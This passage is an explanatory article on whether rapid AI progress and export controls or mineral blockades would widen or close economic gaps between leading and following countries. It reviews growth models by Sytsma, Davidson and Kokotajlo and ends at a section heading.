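# How rapid AI progress could drive national positions apart, and what export controls and other blockades do to the odds

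## What it means for national positions to diverge

National positions in artificial intelligence (AI) diverge when the leading country pulls further ahead because of the lead it already has, and converge when the countries behind catch up. Economists and security analysts disagree about whether very fast AI progress would cause divergence or convergence. Governments already act on one answer or the other. The United States limits sales of its best AI chips to China, and China has drawn up its own limits on minerals that American manufacturers buy.

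### Whether a lead erodes or compounds

The case that a country's lead will erode starts from history. General-purpose technologies, which are used across an economy as steam power and electricity were, have usually spread beyond the country that had them first. Rivals buy the machines, copy the designs, hire the engineers or steal the plans, a process economists call diffusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described this expectation for AI before arguing against it. People who hold this view expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects and shared through trade and theft, and coalitions forming to balance whoever leads. Sytsma (2026) writes in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that their main uncertainty is how fast rivals catch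 up.

Unlike steam power, AI may be able to do research, including research on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp of experts who believe this will widen any gap between countries. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress will depend on the quality of the best available system and no longer be limited by human researchers. The country with the best system will then improve fastest, so its lead can only grow. Shortages of chips or energy might slow the process, but AI might relieve those too, for instance by designing faster chips. Another camp in the survey expects AI to take over much human work but leave the balance between states roughly as it is.

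The compounding argument combines two effects, and the first can occur without the second. Suppose the follower stays exactly six months behind. If capability, on whatever scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, they are four times as good. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) Faster progress increases the ratio even though the delay is the same, and the ratio stops growing once progress stops speeding up. The stronger claim is that the delay itself lengthens, because better AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. That requires the benefits of better AI to stay with the leader for a while, and a follower shares in them if it can read the published methods, steal a model or pay for access to one. Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants, which would limit how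 quickly a leader could pull away, but would slow a follower with fewer plants at least as much.

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that even gradual progress could leave one faction able to take over the world. Sytsma cites the essay for this claim, but Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls one of the essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version. Sytsma concludes from a two-bloc model of the race that neither intuition holds in general.

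### Leaders, followers and gaps

The leader is the country or bloc ahead in AI, and the follower is the one behind. The size of the lead depends on what is measured. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations credits the United States with forty notable AI models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. Segal also reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work large groups of AI chips can do together, while China had 15 percent. By these figures, the American lead over China was 2.7 to 1 in models and 5 to 1 in cluster performance.

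Economic models of the race express such leads in logarithms. With *L* for the leader's income and *F* for the follower's,

gap = ln *L* − ln *F* = ln(*L*/*F*).

The gap therefore depends only on the ratio. Parity is a gap of 0, a twofold lead is a gap of about 0.7, and a hundredfold lead is a gap of about 4.6. Two hypothetical economies of $20 trillion and $10 trillion that both grow at 3 percent a year would reach about $36 trillion and $18 trillion after 20 years. The larger economy would still be twice the size of the smaller one, so the gap in logarithms would be unchanged, even though the difference in dollars would have grown from $10 trillion to about $18 trillion.

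Unequal growth rates quickly change the ratio between two countries' incomes. Sytsma takes as a benchmark a leader whose income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and calculates that two economies starting level would need a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year to get there. Strictly, 26 percent is the leader's growth rate if the follower does not grow at all (1.26 to the twentieth power is roughly 100). If the follower grew at 3 percent, the leader would need to grow at nearly 30 percent (this calculation is not Sytsma's). Economists commonly use 30 percent to define explosive growth. Sytsma points out that with a hundredfold gap, a leader putting a tenth of its income into hardware would spend in one year what the follower's whole economy produces in ten.

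A country has a first-mover advantage when it has better models, more chips or wider use of AI for some months or years, for reasons that will fade. National positions converge if the gap then closes. They diverge if the lead itself has begun to widen the gap, so that it would keep widening even after the original reason for the lead had gone. A gap can also settle at a new level, which is neither convergence nor divergence. For example, a country that discovers a large oil field moves ahead of its neighbour, but the gap stops growing unless the new income keeps raising the country's relative growth.

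### Capability, income and two kinds of decisive advantage

People who say a country is "winning" in AI may mean several things. One is that it leads in capability, so its AI systems are better than anyone else's. Another is that it leads in income, so its economy produces more. Better AI raises income through deployment, the use of AI across the economy, which needs hardware. A model in a laboratory with no machines to run on adds very little to national income.

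Decisive economic advantage is Sytsma's term for a regime in which economic feedback widens the lead faster than the follower can respond. The term describes how the lead is changing, so its present size does not settle whether a country has the advantage. A country with ten times its rival's income lacks it if the gap is shrinking, while a country only slightly ahead may have it if every gain in income buys hardware that brings a further gain. It is less clear how long the advantage must last. Sytsma calls the follower's position "essentially permanent" in the report's preface, but writes in the conclusion that such outcomes are not permanent and that rivals can in principle contest them. The weaker reading fits the definition better, since the definition sets aside large outside shocks and covers only what the follower can do within a strategically relevant time.

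Decisive strategic advantage is an older and much more demanding concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as superiority, in technology and in other respects, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating others may be far harder than threatening to destroy them. Several states can already make that threat with nuclear weapons, but none of them dominates the world. Sytsma holds that a decisive strategic advantage can produce a decisive economic one, and that the economic kind can arise without the strategic kind. Whether wealth on that scale would turn into power over other states depends on deterrence, institutions and political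 choices, and Sytsma leaves that question open. Tom Davidson tried to link wealth to such power in 2025, arguing that a country might come to dominate through economic growth alone.

Two imaginary countries show how much these notions can differ. The first has the best models in the world but very few chips. It leads in capability, but it cannot deploy its systems widely, so its income lags and it gains little experience from use. Its capability lead is also fragile, because developing the next model takes chips too. It might rent its models to foreigners who own the hardware, but it would then depend on their goodwill. This country has no decisive economic advantage. It is very unlikely to have a decisive strategic advantage, though Bostrom's definition does not rule one out, because it does not mention income. Amadori and colleagues list cyberwarfare good enough to disable an opponent's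 means of retaliation as one route to such an advantage, and a small number of extraordinary systems might conceivably be enough for that.

The other country leads in income and has plenty of chips, but only the second-best models. If its firms use AI everywhere, and if developers learn from that use how to improve it, this country may overtake the one that invented the best models and could gain any decisive economic advantage. Segal describes a milder version of this idea among middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union, which expect the spread of AI through their economies to matter at least as much as innovation. Segal concludes, however, that these countries will never catch up if the best models can rapidly improve themselves. Sytsma's simulations do not cover the mixed case, in which different countries lead in capability, deployment and hardware, because one side always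 starts level or ahead in all three.

### Compute, chips and export controls

Compute is the processing power behind AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), that run by the thousand in data centres. Training a model takes compute, and so does running it for users, so a shortage holds back both capability and deployment. Companies can buy chips or rent time on them. When American law stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, many rented time on the same chips in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put such remote access at up to a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Counts of chips by location, like Segal's, can miss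 this rented capacity.

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. A designer such as Nvidia draws the circuits, a fabricator prints them on silicon, other firms assemble and test the result, and data-centre operators install it. All of them rely on equipment and refined materials from elsewhere. Each stage gives the state that controls it some hold over the rest. China's hold is strongest at the beginning of the chain. In 2024 it mined 60 percent and refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The United States' hold comes from chip design and from rules that apply to American technology abroad. After Washington tightened those rules in November 2026, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according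 to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods or technology abroad. The requirement can depend on the item, the destination country, or the buyer's intended use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, and it has controlled advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some processors, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It tightened the controls in November with a rule, in force since the 19th, that requires a licence for chips destined for any data centre in the world that provides large amounts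 of compute to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as new, because earlier controls dealt with the physical shipment of chips and servers.

### Who blockades whom

Here, a blockade is any measure a state uses to withhold chips, equipment, materials, models or markets from another, from export controls to a naval cordon. Its effect on the gap between leader and follower depends mainly on who imposes it. Measured in logarithms, the gap changes each year by the leader's growth minus the follower's. A leader that withholds chips from the follower slows the follower's growth and should widen the gap, while a follower that withholds materials from the leader slows the leader's growth and should narrow it.

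Both kinds of blockade already exist, if one takes the United States as leader and China as follower. The American chip rules are a leader's blockade, and China's rare earth controls are a follower's. China introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October. It paused the new controls a month later, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The paused controls withhold nothing for now, but China can still threaten to restore them.

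The directions are only a first expectation, because a blockade also hurts the state that imposes it, which loses sales and may push its rival to build a substitute. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, opposed the American rules on the grounds that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. China's treatment of the H200 is harder still to classify. Beijing restricted imports of the chip to favour domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter when Financial Express reported on the restrictions in November 2026. The restrictions withhold revenue from the United States, the leader, which should narrow the gap. They also deny compute to China, the follower, which should widen the gap at least until domestic chips make up the shortfall.

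The distinction also matters for reading Sytsma's results. In the report's simulations, the follower imposes restrictions to slow a leader already well ahead. The packages tested include tight controls on advanced compute and rules that steer buyers towards trusted vendors and away from the rival's, which sound like American policy towards China. But a finding that such measures prevent extreme divergence cannot be carried over to controls that the leader imposes, because those act on the follower's position instead of the leader's.

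## Why faster growth could widen an economic lead

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson argues that one country could come to dominate through economic growth, but only if it deliberately tried to stop its technology from spreading. Even this peaceful route would therefore rely on blockades. He describes the essay as speculative and leaves out war to consider only the economics.

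### How growth could feed on size

Today, a country that produces more can buy more machines, but the size of its workforce depends on births and migration, which respond slowly to money. Davidson's first premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove this limit by automating cognitive work and, through robots, physical work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots that do what workers do. The added labour would raise output further, which would pay for more chips and robots.

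The second premise is that growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. The labour loop alone does not guarantee this. If a stock of robots always takes a year to double, output doubles every year, which is very fast but still exponential. The growth rate rises only if the doubling time shrinks. Davidson argues that it would shrink because of feedback that economies already have. For instance, a bigger economy can do more research, and better technology lets the next robots build faster.

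The third premise is that each country's growth depends on its own output, so the larger economy always grows faster than the smaller one. Davidson represents this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*),

where *Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The gap in logarithms widens at a rate of *k* times the difference between the two outputs.

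Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and that two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. (This example is not Davidson's.)

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 51 |

The ratio takes 25 years to rise from 2 to 3, but later rises from 6 to 51 in nine years. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at year 50 and negative output after that. No real economy could reach infinite output, because energy, materials and building times limit growth. The ratio passes 100 only about six months before year 50, so the most dramatic divergence comes where the equation is least believable.

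Davidson's argument does not require the singularity. He imagines a leader whose output is 50 percent larger than the follower's while both grow at 3 percent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind. If output then doubles at least every two years for 14 years, the leader goes through at least seven doublings, and its output becomes at least 128 times the follower's. Davidson thinks it plausible that at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

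The equation also assumes that *k* is the same everywhere and that only total size matters. In the example above, the smaller economy would initially grow faster if its *k* were more than twice the larger one's, perhaps because it invested more of its income. The equation also gives the same growth rate for a rich country of 50 million people and a poor one of a billion with the same total output, though the first would probably be better placed to build AI.

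### Whether growth would accelerate at all

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 560 people from October 2025 to February 2026: 401 members of the general public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. According to the working paper of the same title, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

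Those answers allow for the possibility that AI disappoints, but the economists forecast only slightly faster growth when the survey told them to assume rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog post on the survey, gives their forecasts as 3.3 percent growth in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. At 3.5 percent, an economy takes 20 years to double. Davidson's leader, 14 years ahead, would then be 1.6 times as large as the follower instead of 1.5 times (a calculation from neither source), which is still far from outgrowing the world.

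According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), growth forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The survey suggests that they also disagree about the effects of advanced AI. Even in its rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expected labour force participation to fall only from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They seem to have pictured a world that still needs most of its workers, where Davidson's first premise does not hold.

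How far AI could replace the remaining workers depends partly on bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that AI's effect on growth depends on these bottlenecks and on how easily one input can substitute for another, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises. If AI can design a drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial takes five years, the trial limits how soon the drug can be used. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects progress to be uneven for this reason, faster in mathematics and slower where experiments are expensive. It still predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, on the grounds that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Davidson's argument also requires the new technology to multiply factories and power plants, because a country can't outgrow its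 rivals otherwise. Economists' doubts about that step therefore apply to the rest of his argument too.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

When countries such as the United States and Britain trade freely, each can use what the other produces, so their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. Davidson accepts that this changes his argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It need not actually stop trading. Because it would outgrow the rest even in isolation, it can refuse any deal that would make it lose its lead.

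A coalition could reach a majority of world output sooner than any single country. Davidson concludes that the United States and its allies already have one, putting the American share at about 25 percent, the European Union's at 15, Japan's at 4, Britain's at 3, Canada's at 2 and Australia's at 1.5. These shares add up to only 50.5 percent, so the coalition would lose its majority if even Australia stayed out.

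AI might also give a single country most of the world's output. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold while the rest of the world's stayed the same, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the United States about 70 percent of world output. The same growth would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

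The British case supports this estimate less than it seems to. Davidson's figures put Britain's share of world output at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900, but part of that rise may have come before the industrial revolution, which began only in the later eighteenth century. An eightfold rise over 400 years requires growing about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. To repeat it in 20 years, the United States would need an advantage of more than ten points a year. (Neither calculation is Davidson's.) Britain's rise also left the rest of the world with 92 percent of output. An American rise to 70 percent would cut everyone else's share from 75 percent to 30, so other countries would have much stronger reasons to resist it.

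Britain's lead also didn't last. By Davidson's figures, its share is now back to about 3 percent. His estimate leaves some margin, because the United States would need to grow only a little more than threefold relative to the rest of the world to pass a 50 percent share. But Britain is poor evidence that a leader can make such a gain quickly, or keep it.

### The cost of going it alone

A majority of world output is less useful if the country cannot make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half, and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. Its output might also recover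 quickly. If it doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. Davidson finds it more plausible that the leader would separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate better terms.

This reply works only if the losses are about equal. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its output, while the others lost one third of theirs. Its share would fall to about 43 percent, and the others together would produce more. (These numbers are not Davidson's.) The reply also depends on growth staying fast after the break. If the missing import is the machine that makes the chips, the labour loop stalls until the country can build a substitute.

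### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that technology diffuses, so a follower does not have to repeat the leader's research. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American companies' training techniques to build its R1 model. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers who pay for access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

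Secrecy would also work against the interests of the leader's own firms. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Competing American companies would want to sell AI services to German manufacturers, for example. The new robots would then be made in Germany and build the next generation there. Each sale would benefit the buyer and the seller, but Germans would also learn from it how to make the technology. That would lower America's future share of world output, a loss the selling firm would not bear. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such sales and accept a lower national income in the meantime.

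Kokotajlo reached a similar result from a different model. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares two AI projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as Davidson's ratio grows while the delay stays fixed. If nine tenths of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, representing publicly available discoveries, the distance grows only slightly and the delay shrinks dramatically. To keep its time lead, a project would have to make a large part of the discoveries itself and hoard them. Kokotajlo recalls that England tried something like this with its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints and expertise past customs.

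Davidson therefore adds three conditions: the country or bloc must produce more than half of world output, be willing to give up income in the short term, and be united enough to police its own exporters. He does not think the United States is that united today. A small group that seized power in a coup might change this if it had obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips into an effort to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc from passing 90 percent of world output.

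### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

If a coalition outgrew the rest of the world, its members would have reason to worry that some of them could later do the same to the others. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of output, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc forms at all.

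Davidson thinks a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make unbreakable promises to each other. He is more persuaded by two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, because no smaller group inside it would have an equally strong cause that excluded the others. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

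The reply about governments does not help a coalition, and at today's shares only a coalition could have a majority. In the coalition of American allies above, the United States would have 25 of the 50.5 percent, or almost half. Its partners would have to trust that if the United States grew slightly larger, it would not go on to outgrow them too.

### A small country with a head start

In a discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had overestimated both the diffusion of technology and the need for a large economy. In 2019, Kokotajlo had claimed that leaks and spying would speed up much less than technological progress. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. In the later discussion, he concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion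 (AI progress that speeds up further AI progress) years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else. This assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong embargo on it, though he was not sure that an embargo would work.

Kokotajlo argues that if the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed while foreign engineers still need months to take a product apart and copy it, the copy will be obsolete before it is finished. Davidson replied that AI would do the copying too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up imitation at least as much, because imitators start with more clues.

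Kokotajlo had imagined a follower with no comparable AI for months or longer, while Davidson had pictured a rival six months behind, with Europeans using the AI of both countries. Kokotajlo answered that at such speeds six-month-old AI would hardly be competitive. Davidson largely agreed, and guessed that the lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, who would also think four times as fast. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, which would give other countries equally good AI. If building up industry still took many years after that, they could catch up. Kokotajlo expected industry to expand so fast that by then the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity.

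The disagreement is mostly about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Davidson considered a similar case, in which a single company goes from $1 trillion of physical capital to more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. The company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later thought a few months more plausible. A country with 1 percent of world output would need nearly seven doublings to match the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. To do that within a six-month lead, it would have to double its output every four weeks (this calculation is neither Davidson's nor Kokotajlo's). Kokotajlo's claim therefore requires industrial growth close to the fastest that Davidson considers possible.

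A small country might also struggle to gain the lead. Kokotajlo proposed the example of Israel with a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's compute, but withdrew it because the United States, with more than ten times as much compute, would catch up quickly. He then simply assumed that Israel had superintelligence six months before the United States. Davidson added that the leader would still need existing companies, such as ASML. ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower instead, so it might demand a large share of the gains.

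### Unclaimed resources

Even a country that had outgrown the world might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would stop, and the others would catch up as they approached the same limits. Davidson separately argues that the leader might prevent this by taking resources that no one has claimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might raise its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of this energy would keep its share even after the others had matched its technology.

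In that case the resources preserve a lead that the country already has. They could also create one, but only if the race for them were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 percent of world output, for example, ended up with more than 90 percent of the sun's energy. Davidson gives a reason to doubt this. Other countries could see that they would be at the leader's mercy afterwards, so they would have a strong reason to claim a share while they still could. But the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty, or the first country to arrive might gain an advantage that latecomers could not overcome. Davidson does not say what that advantage would be, and he leaves open whether the race would be winner-takes-all.

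The outcome may depend on rules that do not exist yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges of rapid AI progress, and recommends early work on a legal framework for property claims there. If countries agreed to divide the resources in proportion to their output, a leader with 60 percent of world output would permanently have one and a half times as much as all other countries combined. That would be an enormous advantage, but far smaller than the 99 percent share that accelerating growth seemed to lead to.

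## A two-bloc model of how a lead becomes lasting

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer, but his growth equation has no term for it. Sytsma's model, published in February 2026, includes one. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in capability, deployment and hardware, and weighs what widens each gap against what closes it. The model has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to the follower or ally with it, and the blocs do not trade goods with each other.

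### From better AI to higher income

Each bloc produces one kind of good from capital, human labour and AI labour. Capital here means machines and buildings other than AI hardware. Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so the two kinds of labour simply add up. If a bloc has *H* people and *A* units of AI, and each unit does the work of *η* people, its workforce is *H* + *ηA*. Output per person is then

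*y* = *k*ᵅ [*X*(1 + *ηa*)]¹⁻ᵅ,

where *k* is capital per person, *X* is the quality of the bloc's technology and *a* is the amount of AI deployed per person. The exponent *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Taking logarithms and subtracting the follower's income from the leader's gives the income gap:

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*).

Each Δ is a gap in logarithms. Δ*κ* is the gap in capital per person, Δ*x* the gap in capability, and Δ*z* the gap in deployment, measured by the effective workforce per person (1 + *ηa*). Suppose that the leader has technology twice as good as the follower's, twice the effective workforce per person and the same capital. Its income per person is then 4 to the power of 0.7, or about 2.6 times the follower's. (This example is not Sytsma's.)

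The model therefore compares income per person, while Davidson's argument is about total output. If a leader with 400 million people had 100 times the income per person of a follower with 1.4 billion, its total output would be only about 29 times as large. Sytsma's example, in which the leader spends on hardware in one year what the follower produces in ten, requires the two populations to be equal.

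How much capital the leader has depends on how quickly investment responds. In the fast-capital regime, firms immediately invest until another machine earns only what it costs. If capital costs the same in both blocs, the capital and income gaps then both equal Δ*x* + Δ*z*. In the example above, the income ratio would be 4 instead of 2.6. In the slow-capital regime, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at a rate set by depreciation. The ratio would start at 2.6 and rise towards 4, covering half the distance (in logarithms) in about ten years if capital depreciates at 10 percent a year. Sytsma intends the two regimes as extremes, with real economies between them.

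Sytsma assumes perfect substitution because the RAND report follows *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) in defining artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task people can do. An appendix relaxes this assumption by making the effect of deployment on income depend on how much AI a bloc already uses. While AI is a small part of the workforce, extra deployment adds little to effective labour, so a deployment gap has little effect on income. As AI comes to dominate the workforce, the effect approaches that in the main model. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing of divergence without necessarily preventing it.

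That conclusion holds only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one, which is the only range the appendix considers. Below one, the same formula gives the opposite result. Each extra unit of AI adds less than the one before, and the number of people sets a ceiling on effective labour. (This extension is not Sytsma's.) The elasticity would be below one in an economy held back by tasks that only people can do, as in the bottleneck argument of Aghion, Jones and Jones. A deployment gap could then widen for ever without widening the income gap much.

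Another assumption, that *X* multiplies the work of people as well as that of AI, makes the model more favourable to divergence, because a capability lead then raises income even if the leader deploys no more AI than the follower. Sytsma acknowledges that improvements specific to AI may not behave like technology in general. If better models need more hardware to raise output, a capability lead will raise income by less than the equation implies. Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, so the results do not apply to a leader that loses control of its systems or has to hold them back because it cannot trust them.

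### How each gap changes

Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in Δ*x* = *φ* + λx · Δ*x* + *β* · min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

change in Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ* · Δ*x* + λz · Δ*z* − *τ* · max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

change in Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ* · Δ*y* + λh · Δ*h*

Here Δ*h* is the gap in hardware, which covers chips, data centres and energy together. The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, depending on the scenario, and then fades. A *φ* of 0.5 would by itself give the leader a capability lead of about 65 percent after a year. The three λ terms describe how each gap acts on itself, and the other terms link the gaps to one another.

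| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which the capability gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates for automated AI research |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip plants and data centres |
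| *β* | Capability gained from wider deployment | 0 to 1 | No data |
| *ρ* | Deployment gained from better capability | 0 to 1 | No data |
| *μ* | Hardware gained from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure |
| *τ* | Strength of the hardware throttle | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Head start in capability, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | No data |
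| *η* | Number of people whose work one unit of AI does | 1 to 16 | Round-the-clock work, at up to four times human efficiency |
| *δ* | Depreciation of ordinary capital | 0.07 to 0.12 | National accounts |

A λ of −0.14 means the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The productivity of AI, *η*, appears in none of the three equations, so it does not affect the results once Δ*z* is known. It is needed only to convert a deployment gap into a number of AI workers.

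Sytsma derives the upper limit for λx from estimates that Daniel Eth and Davidson published in 2025. AI software has been doubling in effectiveness about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage stays with the leader, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5.

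This calculation gives the amount by which the gap grows in a year, but in the equation λx is multiplied by the gap. The two agree only when Δ*x* is 1, a capability lead of about 2.7 to 1. At a hundredfold lead, where Δ*x* is 4.6, a λx of 0.5 adds 2.3 a year, more than four times what the estimates support. At small leads it adds too little. (This objection is not Sytsma's.)

### The hardware throttle

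Deployment needs machines, so Sytsma adds a throttle that acts whenever the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. Hardware is binding in that case and slack otherwise. The throttle reduces the annual growth of the deployment gap by *τ* times the excess. With a deployment gap of 1.0, a hardware gap of 0.4 and a *τ* of 0.5, the reduction is 0.3 a year. Binding hardware also limits learning, because a developer learns only from systems that run. The capability equation therefore uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. When hardware is binding, the income gap also uses Δ*h* in place of Δ*z*.

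The throttle compares the two blocs' gaps and takes no account of whether either is short of machines. If both had the same number of chips and plenty to spare, Δ*h* would be 0, and the throttle would act as soon as the leader deployed more AI than the follower. Conversely, Δ*h* rises in the same way whether the leader builds a data centre or the follower loses one. A blockade that deprived the follower of chips would therefore loosen the throttle on the leader's deployment lead, though the leader had gained no hardware. (Sytsma does not discuss either case.)

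### What happens when the head start ends

Suppose the head start is over, so *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are zero. Two blocs that are exactly level stay level. If one is slightly ahead, its lead either shrinks towards zero or grows. If it grows, the leader has a decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense.

The size of the lead does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. If all the gaps were twice as large, every term in the equations would double, including the throttle, so the leader would gain or lose ground twice as fast. A larger head start can, however, make a growing gap extreme sooner.

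Because the gaps are in logarithms, doubling the income gap squares the ratio of incomes. If the gap grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70 percent a year, it doubles about once a year. A leader that starts twice as rich as the follower would then be 4 times as rich after about one year, 16 times after two, and 256 times after three.

The simplest route to divergence is an intelligence explosion, which in this model means a positive λx. The capability gap then grows at a rate of at least λx, even if developers learn nothing from wider use of AI. The gap doubles in about seven years at a λx of 0.1, and in less than a year and a half at 0.5. Diffusion of deployment and hardware cannot stop this, because neither appears in the capability equation with a minus sign.

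AI that speeds up AI research is not enough to make λx positive, because λx is what remains after diffusion. If AI doubled the leader's pace but the leader's discoveries leaked quickly, λx could still be negative. In Kokotajlo's comparison of AI projects to cars on a motorway, the wind that pushes both cars would add nothing to λx, because it gives neither an advantage.

### The deployment flywheel

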